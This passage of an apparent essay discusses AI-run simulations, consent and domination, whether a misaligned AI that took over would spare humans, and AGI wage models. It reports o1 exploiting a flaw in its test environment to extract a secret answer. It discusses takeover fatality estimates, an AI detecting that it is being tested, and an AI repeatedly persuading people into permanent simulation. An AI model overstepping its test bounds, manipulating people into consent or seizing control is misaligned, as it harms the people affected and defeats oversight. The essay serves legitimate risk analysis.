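A mixture of the first and third designs looks better than either solitary world. A few hundred humans could share a world in which the strangers in the street are unconscious characters. The residents would keep the relationships that matter most to them, and far fewer people would have to agree about what the world should be like. They would still disagree about some things, as Ana, Ben and Chloe did. The mixture wouldn't help Dora either, because her daughter could join a different group.

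## Deception, consent and the freedom to leave

Dora's daughter can join a different group only if the machines let her. Even in a shared world full of real people, the machines would set the terms on which everyone lived. Four things could be wrong with this, however much people enjoyed it. The machines might deceive people, put them there without their consent, stop them from leaving, or simply have power over them. *The Matrix* combines all four, so it is a poor guide to which of them matters. Cases that involve only one are more helpful.

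### One wrong at a time

Suppose Ines asks her friends to stage an adventure for her some time in the next year, without telling her when. She can end it at any point by saying a certain word. She later finds what looks like a lost masterpiece in her attic, and she is thrilled until her friends admit they staged it. They deceived her, but she had asked them to, and the harm is a brief disappointment. Deceiving someone about the whole world is far more serious because it brings other wrongs with it. A person who doesn't know there is an outside can't ask to leave, complain about whoever is in charge, or refuse their terms.

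Tomas is unconscious after a crash, and a hospital connects him to a simulated garden while his body heals. When he comes round, a nurse explains where he is and shows him the way out. The hospital didn't get his consent, but doctors often treat unconscious patients without it. Once he knows the truth and can leave, staying is his choice. The lack of consent would matter much more if he could never go back, for example because the hospital had destroyed his brain to copy it.

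Wen and a hundred other settlers build a ship and leave for another star. They all agreed to go, they run the ship together, and they know it can't carry enough fuel to turn back. Ten years later Wen wants to go home. She has lost something, because she can't revise a choice she made when she was younger, but nobody is holding her captive. People may reasonably take that kind of risk. The risk is greater in a simulation that might change what they care about, because they know less about who they will be when they have to live with the decision.

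Samira moves into a simulation knowing that it is one. She tries the exit every evening, and it always opens. The AI system that runs the simulation could lock the exit, alter her surroundings or switch her off, and only its goodwill prevents this. It never does, so her daily life is just like a free person's, which makes it harder to say what is wrong with her life.

| | Deceived? | Agreed? | Able to leave? | In another's power? |
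|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people in *The Matrix* | Yes | No | Hardly ever | Yes |
| Cypher, if he gets his wish | Yes, at his own request | Yes | No | Yes |
| A child born inside who knows the truth | No | No | Depends on what is outside | Yes |
| Samira | No | Yes | As long as the machine allows it | Yes |

### Cypher's bargain

In The Matrix, Cypher knowingly chooses to return to the simulation. He tells Agent Smith that he knows his steak doesn't exist and that the Matrix makes it seem juicy, but after nine years outside, he has concluded that "ignorance is bliss". The worst thing about his bargain is that he has to betray his friends, which has nothing to do with simulations. But it would be a bad deal even if it hurt nobody else, because once the machines have erased his memory, he can't check whether they kept their promise. If they made him poor instead of rich, he wouldn't know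 that they had promised him anything.

In *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix*, the philosopher James Pryor grants that the experience is probably all anyone values in a steak, but he denies that this is true of everything. In one example, a hypnotist offers to put $10 in your bank account if your friends may make fun of you behind your back. He will make you forget the arrangement, and you will never find out about the teasing. At least 95 per cent of Pryor's students turn the money down. Their answers suggest that people care about things they will never experience, but $10 is too small a sum to show how much they care. Pryor admits that he doesn't know how to weigh such concerns against pleasant experience, and that plugging in could be reasonable if the real world were nasty enough.

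Pryor then looks for something that people born in the Matrix would want and don't have. Their physicists are probably wrong about the laws of nature, but few people would start a revolution over that. Having fake friends would be worse, but people in the Matrix have real companions. Pryor tests how much this matters by imagining that you are about to move to a distant colony with your memory wiped, and can spend your savings now on your life there. Most people he knows would pay for real companions over perfect imitations, even if that meant more cockroaches in the flat.

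Pryor concludes that they lack control over their future. The machines keep the simulated world near the end of the twentieth century, so presumably they reset it from time to time. You could open a restaurant there, but a reset would wipe out any social change. The machines would also have to sabotage any computer scientists who came close to building an AI. Pryor thinks "being in charge of our own lives" means the same inside the simulation as outside, so residents lack this control even if Chalmers is right that their words refer to simulated things. A lifelong resident's "steak", for example, may mean simulated steak. If the Matrix weren't a kind of slavery and people still had one another, Pryor says, "maybe it wouldn't be so bad after all".

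Pryor complains of both futile effort and subjection to somebody else. If natural floods destroyed every civilisation after a century, long-term efforts would be just as futile, but nobody would be a slave. If the machines never reset anything and left the computer scientists alone, effort would no longer be futile, but the machines could still step in whenever they liked. His examples don't settle whether that power would be bad if the machines never used it.

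### A kind master

One long tradition holds that it would. In *Domination and Subordination*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) traces it to the Romans. For them, free people had legal protection in a standard range of choices, whatever anyone else wished. A slave had no such protection, however much latitude the master gave. Pettit calls this lack of protection domination, and in modern versions of the theory any degree of it makes a person less free. He told Persuasion that the Romans thought being free meant not having a boss, and that they illustrated this with a slave whose master is kind and gentle.

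Samira is unfree by this standard, although she agreed to her situation and the door opens every time. Robert Sparrow applies the theory to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, arguing that even a superintelligence that cared about us would make us its slaves. He thinks freedom requires a kind of equality that pets don't have with their owners.

According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, the philosopher Morgan Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might be very bad for us, but thinks it would not make us less free if it were the right kind of agent. Such an agent would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons.

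Luck's reply is stronger when the masters are machines than when they are human. A kind slave-owner may lose his temper, fall into debt or leave the estate to a cruel son, so his slaves have reason to want legal protection. People ruled by an AI whose goals were certain to stay good wouldn't need that protection. But people inside a simulation couldn't confirm that the AI's goals were good, because it would control the evidence. They would therefore have a practical reason to want protection even if Luck is right about freedom.

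Pettit is replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argued in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order* that people's real objection is to standing below other people. If Kolodny is right, it isn't obvious that anyone could have the same complaint about a machine. Nobody feels inferior to the weather, even though it can kill them, but a system that understands people and makes decisions for them is much more like a ruler than like the weather.

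### Control of the hardware

Yampolskiy quotes Daniel Faggella's proposal for a single AI to guard the world's computers. In Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly*, Faggella predicts that the great powers will spend the rest of this century competing for the computers that house human experience and AI. He says that whoever controls those computers "effectively controls human destiny". The contenders he considers include chip makers, AI laboratories, consumer technology companies and governments.

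The claim is an exaggeration for people who can take off a headset. It is almost literally true for the inhabitants of a pure simulation, since the owner of the computer can pause, edit or delete them. In an impure simulation, the owner also controls the inhabitants' food and air. This is hard to reconcile with Faggella's earlier hope that people in separate virtual worlds would enjoy complete freedom, because the AI that looked after the hardware would still have power over them, even if they had none over one another.

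Rodley (2025) points out in *The Virtual Society* that residents of an ordinary town can still meet and trade during a blackout, while residents of a virtual town lose access to it as soon as its servers fail. Rodley proposes five kinds of protection against abuse: reduced motives for it, safeguards that nobody can alter, a government with many stakeholders, transparency combined with privacy, and emergency measures.

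These resemble the provisions of a constitution, and constitutions work partly because citizens can strike, protest or fight. People in pods can do none of those things. Some people could stay outside to guard an off switch, but if AI systems run everything physical, the guards would depend on those systems too, as would anyone else who had never entered a simulation. Domination is therefore an objection to letting AI systems control the physical world, whether or not anyone lives in a simulation. A simulation would add control over what people can find out.

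### Choosing to forget

Yampolskiy thinks it is probably desirable for users to forget, by some technological means, that they aren't in base reality. This would spare them solipsism syndrome, a feeling that the world outside one's own mind isn't real. But it would conflict with other parts of his proposal. He wants people who share a universe to be able to separate, and he wants users to compare their universe with others. Users who believed there was only one universe couldn't ask to do either.

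A machine could avoid this problem by waking people every ten years, restoring their memories and asking whether they wanted to go back into the simulation. That would be better than a single irreversible decision. But each time, they would have to weigh ten years of friendships against a world they barely remembered. The experience machine surveys suggest that many people prefer to keep whatever life they have, so repeatedly choosing to return would be weak evidence that life in the simulation was good.

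People may also not need to forget that their world is simulated. Rodley argues that a fully immersive society could be good for people who knew this, as players of today's virtual worlds do. Solipsism should be less of a worry in a world they share with other humans.

### Consent to a more persuasive AI

People might agree to enter a simulation only because the AI asking them argues much better than they do. Patients face a mild version of this problem when a surgeon recommends an operation, but they can consult another surgeon who knows as much and gains nothing from the answer. Someone deciding whether to enter a simulation would need an adviser as capable as the AI and independent of it, and there may not be one if the same AI systems run everything.

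The machine also has an advantage if entry is permanent, because it can ask again after every refusal. Suppose each conversation persuades only 5 per cent of the people who are still outside. After a hundred conversations, the share who have held out is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

In *Friendship is Optimal*, CelestAI empties the Earth in much this way without breaking its rule about consent. A limit on how often the machine may ask for consent would protect people better than a longer consent form. So would a trial that left the person's memory intact and ended automatically unless they asked to stay.

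### Children born inside

Children born in a simulation haven't agreed to live there, but no child agrees to the life they are born into. Parents can still leave a child able to choose a different life later. Amish communities, for example, wait until people are nearly adult before baptising them, and roughly 85 per cent join. Some of them may have joined without wanting to stay, because leaving is hard for someone who finished school at fourteen and has few friends outside.

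Leaving would be much harder for a child raised in a pod. They would have weak muscles and little immunity, and the world outside might suit only machines. Pryor imagines a man called Jeremy who believes in the Matrix so firmly that he would go insane and die if anyone showed him the truth, so the freedom to leave is no use to him. To give children a real choice, the machines would have to tell them the truth early, keep their bodies fit, and maintain somewhere outside worth going to. Children who existed only in the simulation would need bodies built for them. Rodley leaves open whether and how anyone would raise a family in virtual reality.

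### Danaher's virtual utopia

Some writers recommend moving into virtual worlds voluntarily, with no captor. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes the end of work but worries about automation's other effects. He thinks it blocks human achievement, makes the world harder to understand, monopolises attention, manipulates and dominates people, and turns them into passive recipients of wellbeing. People could merge with machines to stay useful, but Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia", in which they retreat to worlds that the technology sustains and pursue their goals there.

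In *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, Danaher compares virtual worlds to sport. Athletes accept arbitrary rules and still achieve things that matter, he argues, and players in a virtual world can likewise develop skills, make friends and help one another. He also borrows Nozick's idea of a "meta-utopia", a framework that lets people create and join whatever communities suit them. On Earth these communities would compete for land, but computers have room for many more and make it easier to keep the peace between them. Danaher thinks that "things may not be so bad" if nobody is deceived, people enter freely and they can "plug out" at any moment.

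Danaher's conditions deal with deception, consent and exit, but not with power. Someone has to run the framework, and in a virtual world that is whoever runs the computers. People who retreated there to escape machines that manipulate and dominate them would depend on machines for everything they saw. He takes seriously the worry that virtual reality could make people listless and compliant, and answers that better design and regulation can help, but that works only while people can still regulate the machines.

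The Irish Times objects that players may follow a moral code and enjoy themselves, but the value to humanity is less clear if games are their main form of existence. Danaher replied that games and fiction are products of human culture and can't be cut off from its history. That answers the charge that virtual worlds lack a past, but it doesn't show that a life spent entirely in games would be worthwhile. Athletes entertain people who have spent the week on other things, and have lives outside sport themselves. Danaher's own claim is more modest than the scenario, since he expects people with biological bodies to always live partly in the physical world.

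### Andreessen's "reality privilege"

The investor Marc Andreessen made a blunter case in a 2021 interview, quoted in Rough Type's *Meanings of the metaverse*. He said that a small minority have "Reality Privilege": beautiful surroundings, plenty to do and fascinating people to meet. For everybody else, he thinks, online life is or will be immeasurably richer than the physical world around them. He answers critics who want to improve reality first by saying that it has had 5,000 years to get good and still fails most people.

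Nicholas Carr, who writes Rough Type, objects that the privileged would own the virtual worlds, profit from them, and have the real beaches to themselves, and could stop feeling responsible for everyone else. He doesn't expect equality inside those worlds either, since Nike was already filing trademark applications for digital shoes. Carr also quotes the game designer Jane McGonigal, who argued in 2011 that games satisfy people better than reality does because they are designed to. She concluded that we should make reality more like a game, whereas Andreessen wants people to move out of reality.

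Andreessen's figure of 5,000 years is misleading, because most of the progress is recent. In 1800 more than 40 per cent of children died before age five, and now fewer than 4 per cent do. His argument is even weaker if AI systems run the economy. A person in a pod would use about as much energy as the average person uses now, so the machines could use that energy for better towns instead. A simulation is better only for things that can't exist in large enough numbers for everyone, such as private islands.

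Fortune (2026) reports a related argument by Erik Torenberg of a16z, Andreessen's investment firm. Torenberg says human life has never been unmediated, because people have always put things like horses, money and governments between themselves and nature. That is true, but none of these replaced everything a person could see, and people can stop using some of them, such as horses, when they choose.

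The novelist Liu Cixin worries about the species rather than the individual. According to *Masters of the Metaverse*, he thinks humanity must choose between exploring outer space and turning inward to virtual reality, which he calls a dead end. People's free consent doesn't answer this objection, because even if each person chose the simulation for good reasons, humanity might never explore space. Machines might explore it while people stayed in the simulation, but Liu wants humans to go.

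### How much time people spend in virtual worlds now

Faggella sees Japan as a preview of a "Great Virtual Escape". He cites reports of more than a million people who shut themselves away at home, and a study in which 30 per cent of 2,706 men and 26 per cent of 2,570 women weren't looking for a relationship. Neither figure shows that virtual worlds are the cause.

The economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst provide better evidence. They asked whether improved video games had led young American men to work less. Between 2000 and 2015, annual working hours fell by 12 per cent among men aged 21 to 30 and by 8 per cent among men aged 31 to 55. In time-use surveys, young men's gaming rose from about 2 hours a week in 2004–07 to 3.4 hours in 2012–15.

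Men who can't find work also have more time to play, so these trends alone don't show that games drew anyone away from a job. Aguiar and colleagues therefore estimated how young men normally divide extra free time. Gaming had grown by more than the extra time could explain, and they attributed the rest to better technology. In a 2017 working paper, they calculated that better games and other recreational computing had cut young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 per cent, or 36 to 72 minutes of a forty-hour week. Young men's hours had fallen more than older men's, and this effect accounted for 38 to 79 per cent of the difference. The estimate depends on the assumption that technology explains the rest of the growth in gaming, but some men may have played more because their friends did.

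Gaming differs greatly from living in a simulation. Even after the increase, it took up about 3 per cent of young men's waking hours. Players know that they are playing a game, and they can stop without losing their home or their family. Their behaviour is evidence of how attractive a part-time virtual life is when leaving is easy, but almost no evidence of what they would do if they were offered a virtual life that was permanent, or if everyone they knew had already accepted one.

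## Whether AI systems in control would keep humans at all

Machines with full control of the world would offer everyone a permanent virtual life only if they chose to keep people alive, and they might not. They could kill everyone, or ignore people and leave them to survive on their own if they can. If the machines did want to keep people, they could leave them a reserve on Earth, support them in ordinary towns, or put them in a simulation.

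In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures with AI, which Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the "conquerors" scenario, AI gets rid of humans because it considers them a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. A "zookeeper" AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. A "benevolent dictator" AI runs society by strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing.

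None of the book's twelve scenarios exactly matches one in which machines run the world and keep humans in a pleasant simulation. The benevolent dictator comes closest. It divides the Earth into sectors, including one for people who want to explore virtual worlds while the AI looks after their bodies, but they can live in a physical sector instead.

### The price of ten billion people

Suppose the machines keep ten billion people and spend 10 kilowatts on each, nearly five times the earlier estimate for a person in an impure simulation. The total is

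10¹⁰ × 10⁴ watts = 10¹⁴ watts

That is about five times the world's present energy use, but only 0.06 per cent of the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the Earth. Keeping everyone would take about a quarter of a trillionth of the Sun's total output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

Keeping the Earth as it is would take more power. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, according to Yudkowsky in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). That is about 1,700 times the power in the calculation above.

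However, the AI would probably lose more from delay than from the power it used to keep people alive. An AI that wants to spread through the universe loses some galaxies with every month it waits, because cosmic expansion carries them out of reach. Building industry as fast as possible could wreck the climate or even boil the oceans, so to keep people alive the AI would have to slow down or get them to shelter first. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that this would probably delay the AI by less than a month. He thinks it would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had guessed at a billionth to a trillionth in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares.

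### Why machines might spend nothing

Yudkowsky agrees that keeping humans would take a tiny share of an AI's resources but denies that this protects anyone. He compares the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth to $77 out of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he won't send it to you for that reason alone. On the same scale, the power for ten billion people at 10 kilowatts each comes to about four cents, but an AI that didn't care about them would still have no reason to provide it.

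Soares gives three reasons an indifferent AI would kill people rather than leave them alone. If it takes the sunlight, the Earth freezes. It can also burn the biosphere for energy, and people who have built one superintelligence might build another that competes with it. A commenter replied that the machines would have the resources to assign several superintelligent guards to each person. If each guard needed a hundred of the 1,000-watt chips in the earlier estimates, two guards per person would raise the total power needed to about five trillionths of the Sun's output. Fear of rivals is therefore a weak reason to kill people if the AI has any wish to keep them, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to provide guards.

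People might survive neglect if the machines had modest ambitions. Yudkowsky doubts that the machines' ambitions would be modest, because companies want AI that keeps trying. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret answer. This shows persistence at a set task, which is very different from wanting all the sunlight. But a lazy AI might also build a more energetic one to do its work. And as Greenblatt notes, rapid industrial growth would happen even if only some of the AI systems wanted it, unless the others reached an agreement with them to prevent it or fought them.

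People also could not count on their labour being useful enough for AI systems to keep them. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the work needed to make hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist. If people's labour is worth less to an AI than the land and sunlight they use, the AI gains more by taking the land and sunlight.

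The idea that machines might keep us as pets goes back at least to 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that they might if we were lucky. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, they answer a related question, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* The number of horses has fallen by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910, and most of those left are kept because people like them. If people could buy artificial horses that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride, even fewer would remain. By the same reasoning, an AI that enjoyed human company could design companions it enjoyed more.

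The comparison with horses shows that being likeable wouldn't protect us. But some people are attached to one particular horse and wouldn't trade it for a better one. Humans would be safe from replacement if an AI felt that way about them, and the two sides disagree about how likely an AI is to form that kind of attachment.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

An AI with even a weak wish to keep people might do so, because it takes so few resources. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on minor goals such as treating fictional characters well. He thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it.

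Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that most ways an AI could care a little about humans would turn out badly. Just as people who want to preserve nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might change them to suit its tastes. It might grant everyone's wishes, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous.

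One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples is close to a pure simulation. The AI decides that it can't spare much matter for humans, so it copies their brains into a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master the environment then become dictators until the stars die out. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict this, but the example shows that an AI could care enough to keep people in a simulation without caring whether they enjoyed it.

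An AI's slight concern for humans might also be too weak to save them. Suppose 10²¹ stars are within reach, and sparing ten billion people means giving up a hundred-billionth of those stars, which is ten billion, or one per person. If the AI values every extra star as much as the last, it will spare people only if it values each of them more than a star. A weaker concern is enough only if the AI cares less about extra stars once it has plenty, or sets aside part of its resources for minor goals, as people do.

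Greenblatt gives rough estimates of what would happen to humans if misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that seriously violate their developers' intentions, took over. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the systems would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, and about a 70 per cent chance that they would have this motivation and that it would be enough. It might not be enough if the systems were racing one another, were impatient, or never got round to such a minor goal. They might also kill many people to win control. Overall, he gives extinction a 25 per cent chance and expects about half of all people to die.

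Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI copies their brains into a computer and they wouldn't accept this on reflection. If machines forced people into a pure simulation, he could therefore count them as dead, however happy their copies were.

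### Research, repairs and trade

Machines might keep humans to study them, but a few thousand people would probably be enough, as they are for opinion polls. Scientific value is therefore a reason to keep some humans alive, but little reason to keep billions.

funnyfranco (2025), in *Living with AGI*, suggests that people could serve as backup caretakers who would repair the machines after a disaster. The AI would keep a small population comfortable so that nobody wanted to rebel, although people might still resist limits on having children. The author admits that the AI could almost certainly design a better backup, and doesn't expect humans to survive. A reader's comment on *Living with AGI* raises the possibility that simulated happy agents could replace the humans. But simulated people couldn't repair a power station, and neither could someone in a pod. Caretakers would need to live in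 the physical world and practise their skills there.

An AI might preserve humans because others would give it something in return. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save the information in human brains and sell it to aliens. Trade might not require contact. In acausal trade, parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, people who had kept control of their own AI might promote the goals of distant AI systems that they expected to spare their makers. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Value porosity* announces a draft paper by Bostrom whose theory could be part of a "Hail Mary" approach of this kind, for use if nobody is confident of controlling AI.

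The commenter who doubted Greenblatt's figures objects that the aliens would need a very specific kind of kindness, one that made them sad about the loss of humans in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. Soares says that one theory of cooperation without contact has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. Even if an AI sold our brain scans, the buyers would decide whether to revive us and in what kind of world. Trade could therefore lead to a pleasant simulation, but somebody other than our own AI might run it.

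### An AI that suspects it is being judged

The scheme for discouraging hostile AI systems with trillions of simulations relies on what Bostrom calls "anthropic capture", in which an AI suspects that it is in a simulation and behaves in ways it expects its simulators to reward. Habdank (2026) writes in *A testable framework for AI alignment* that Bostrom has in mind an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals. Simulators would need few resources to reward such an AI, for example by letting it calculate digits of pi for a thousand years. They would find it much harder to reward an AI that wanted galaxies.

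Roughly, the AI gains by sparing people if

(p − q) × R > c

- p is the chance that it is in a simulation whose makers reward it for sparing humans.
- q is the chance that they reward it for killing them.
- R is the reward, as a share of what the AI could otherwise get.
- c is the cost of sparing people, measured in the same way.

If p is 1 per cent, q is zero and c is a billionth, any reward above a ten-millionth is enough. Christiano suggests that a civilisation that kept control of its AI could provide such a reward. It could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and give resources to those that behave kindly.

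In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would recognise the real world because it would be the first place large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist. The AI could also make a brilliant stock trade and watch a billion human trades follow, which testers could hardly fake.

These are good objections to any simulation an AI company could build today, but they don't rule out much more advanced simulators. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such beings have no particular reason to care what happens to us, and might even want the AI to kill us. In that case p and q could cancel out, though probably not exactly, since simulators descended from humans would have more reason to reward mercy than murder. But simulators who were only studying history might give no reward, and then R would be zero.

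The AI's estimate of p could also depend on physics. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom imagines a quantum coin flip that decides whether there will be a simulator who runs vast numbers of simulations. If only one result happens, the chance that we are simulated is about 50 per cent, provided we don't favour hypotheses with more observers. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both results happen, so simulated observers would seem to greatly outnumber unsimulated ones.

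Even an AI that was sure of being watched would have to guess what its judges wanted. Habdank proposes to remove the guesswork by giving AI systems a worldview in which the simulators use human lives as training data and would end the simulation, and the AI with it, if those lives stopped being useful. Manipulated or uniform lives would make poor data, so an AI that believed this would have reason to leave people free, and a strong reason not to put them in a comfortable illusion. Habdank proposes experiments to test whether such beliefs would make AI systems behave better.

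### When a simulation would beat a reserve

If the machines have a reason to keep people, they still have to choose how to keep them. The table compares the options for ten billion people.

| | Power | Share of the Sun's output | What the machines must build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve on an intact Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight | 450 trillionths | Almost nothing |
| Sealed habitats | About 10¹⁴ watts | A quarter of a trillionth | Shelters with farms |
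| Impure simulation | About 10¹⁴ watts | A quarter of a trillionth | Pods, and implants that write sensations |
| Pure simulation, at 10,000 watts per brain | About 10¹⁴ watts | A quarter of a trillionth | Brain scanners and working emulations |
| Stored brain scans | Almost none | Almost none | Brain scanners |

Greenblatt also expects preserving the Earth to use the most of the AI's eventual resources and keeping people only as emulations to use the least, perhaps a trillionth.

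Sealed habitats would free the planet's surface just as a simulation would, and their residents wouldn't need brain implants. The main advantage of a simulation over habitats is that it takes up less space. Ten billion people in pods of ten cubic metres each would fit into a cube less than five kilometres across. Habitats with 1,000 square metres per person would need ten million square kilometres of floor, about the area of Canada. If each square metre took five tonnes of structure and shielding, the habitats would use 50 trillion tonnes of material, or about 0.002 per cent of the asteroid belt. Only an AI that tried to avoid any waste would choose pods for that reason. Pods would also stop people from interfering with the machinery, though guards could do that too.

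A reserve on Earth has an advantage over a simulation because the Earth already produces food and air without the machines' help, and people can live on it without surgery. A simulation would need implants that nobody can build yet, and its inhabitants would die if the machines stopped maintaining it. At a million pods a day, moving ten billion people in would take 27 years, and the Earth would have to stay habitable until the last person had moved. Finishing within a year would require about 27 million pods a day.

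An AI would need an unusual combination of values to prefer keeping humans in a simulation. It would have to care about the people who exist now, or it could replace them with others who were easier to please. It would have to want their lives to be both pleasant and varied, because it could keep them alive in a shelter or give them pleasure with electrodes without building a simulation. It would have to care little whether they had contact with the physical world or control over their own future. It would also need another use for the Earth or a strong fear of interference, because otherwise it could make people happy where they already live.

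An AI that respected people's control over their lives could still build simulations for those who asked for them, as Tegmark's benevolent dictator does. But it would also have to keep the outside world habitable for anyone who refused or later wanted to leave.

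## How economists and AI researchers picture an AI-run economy

Economists who model a fully automated economy usually include markets and private property, and leave out any AI that chooses to keep and support people in towns, reserves or pods. In their models, people can earn wages, own some of the machines, or receive money from someone who does.

None of these sources of income is secure. Wages depend on employers still wanting human workers. Ownership helps only those who have it, and the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares. Transfers depend on politics. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, but since 2016 its politicians have set the payment below what the original formula would give.

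### Wages tied to the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to use computing power to do every kind of useful work. Computers wouldn't necessarily do all of this work, because some of it might take more computing than it is worth.

He divides work into bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Bottleneck work probably includes producing energy, growing food, moving goods and doing science. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and literature. If machines couldn't do some bottleneck job, the limited number of people would hold back the whole economy. So as computing becomes abundant, firms use it for every bottleneck job, although people may go on working alongside the machines.

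From then on, a worker is worth the computing that the worker saves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

- Q is the computing power in the economy.
- H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers.
- A is the output that one unit of computing produces.

Each worker's wage is then A times the computing needed to replace that worker. People in supplementary jobs earn less than this, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

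As a rough example, suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, about the recent cloud price of an Nvidia H100. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, and Carlsmith's estimate was 10¹⁵.

| Computing needed to replace the worker | Chips | Hourly wage | Yearly wage for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations per second | 1 | $3 | $6,000 |
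| 10¹⁶ | 10 | $30 | $60,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $3,000 | $6 million |

The range is too wide to serve as a forecast. A whole brain is also a poor measure of what most jobs require, since a program that answers routine letters needn't do everything a clerk's brain does. Computing gets cheaper too, and if its price halved every two and a half years, the $30 wage would fall below $2 within a decade.

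Restrepo nevertheless shows that, in his model, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If they didn't, workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. The argument assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources, but a zone would also need land and energy, and its residents would have to outbid the machines for them. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AI to expand the supply of both. He also notes that people own land as well as labour, though that does little for people who rent.

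Labour's share of total income can't exceed H / (Q + H), where H is the computing power of human brains and Q is that of computers. This limit tends to zero as Q grows. Restrepo puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁶ each come to 80,000 times as much. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match the brains in about sixteen years, and labour's share would then be at most a half. Ten years later it would be at most 0.1 per cent.

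A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a decent income. If the economy grew a thousandfold while labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 0.06 per cent, total wages would stay the same. Nearly everything else would go to the owners of computing. A 1 per cent tax would raise ten times as much as the whole world produces today, easily enough to support everyone. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource like land, but his model can't show whether anyone would adopt either.

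The title refers to what people would lose even if they were comfortable. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024) are less reassuring about wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide work into small tasks and measure each task's complexity by how much computing a machine needs to do it. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity and only people can do the rest, but that level rises over time.

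Automation can lower wages because it crowds workers into fewer tasks. New capital, such as factories and robots, raises wages because there is more for people to do alongside it. Labour stays scarce, and wages stay above what a machine would earn for the same work, as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do.

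Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines able to do 61 per cent of tasks (Φ) and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. Labour is scarce at that point because capital per unit of labour exceeds Φ/(1 − Φ), which is about 1.6. With no added capital, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82 per cent of tasks. Keeping it scarce when machines can do 99 per cent would take more than twenty times the starting capital. If capital falls short, a worker earns only what a machine would, which with these settings is about 36 per cent of the starting wage.

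| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise along with output, which grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about the ninth year |

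After the collapse in the two AGI scenarios, output grows by 18 per cent a year. The model's single representative household owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wages fall. A real household that owned no capital would lose wages without receiving any capital income.

This is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee, because he compares the AGI economy with an earlier one that has no computing, and his model includes no other machinery. The low wage in Korinek and Suh's model is also what workers there could earn without any machines. Today's workers earn more than that because capital needs people to work with it, and neither model guarantees the extra income once capital no longer needs them.

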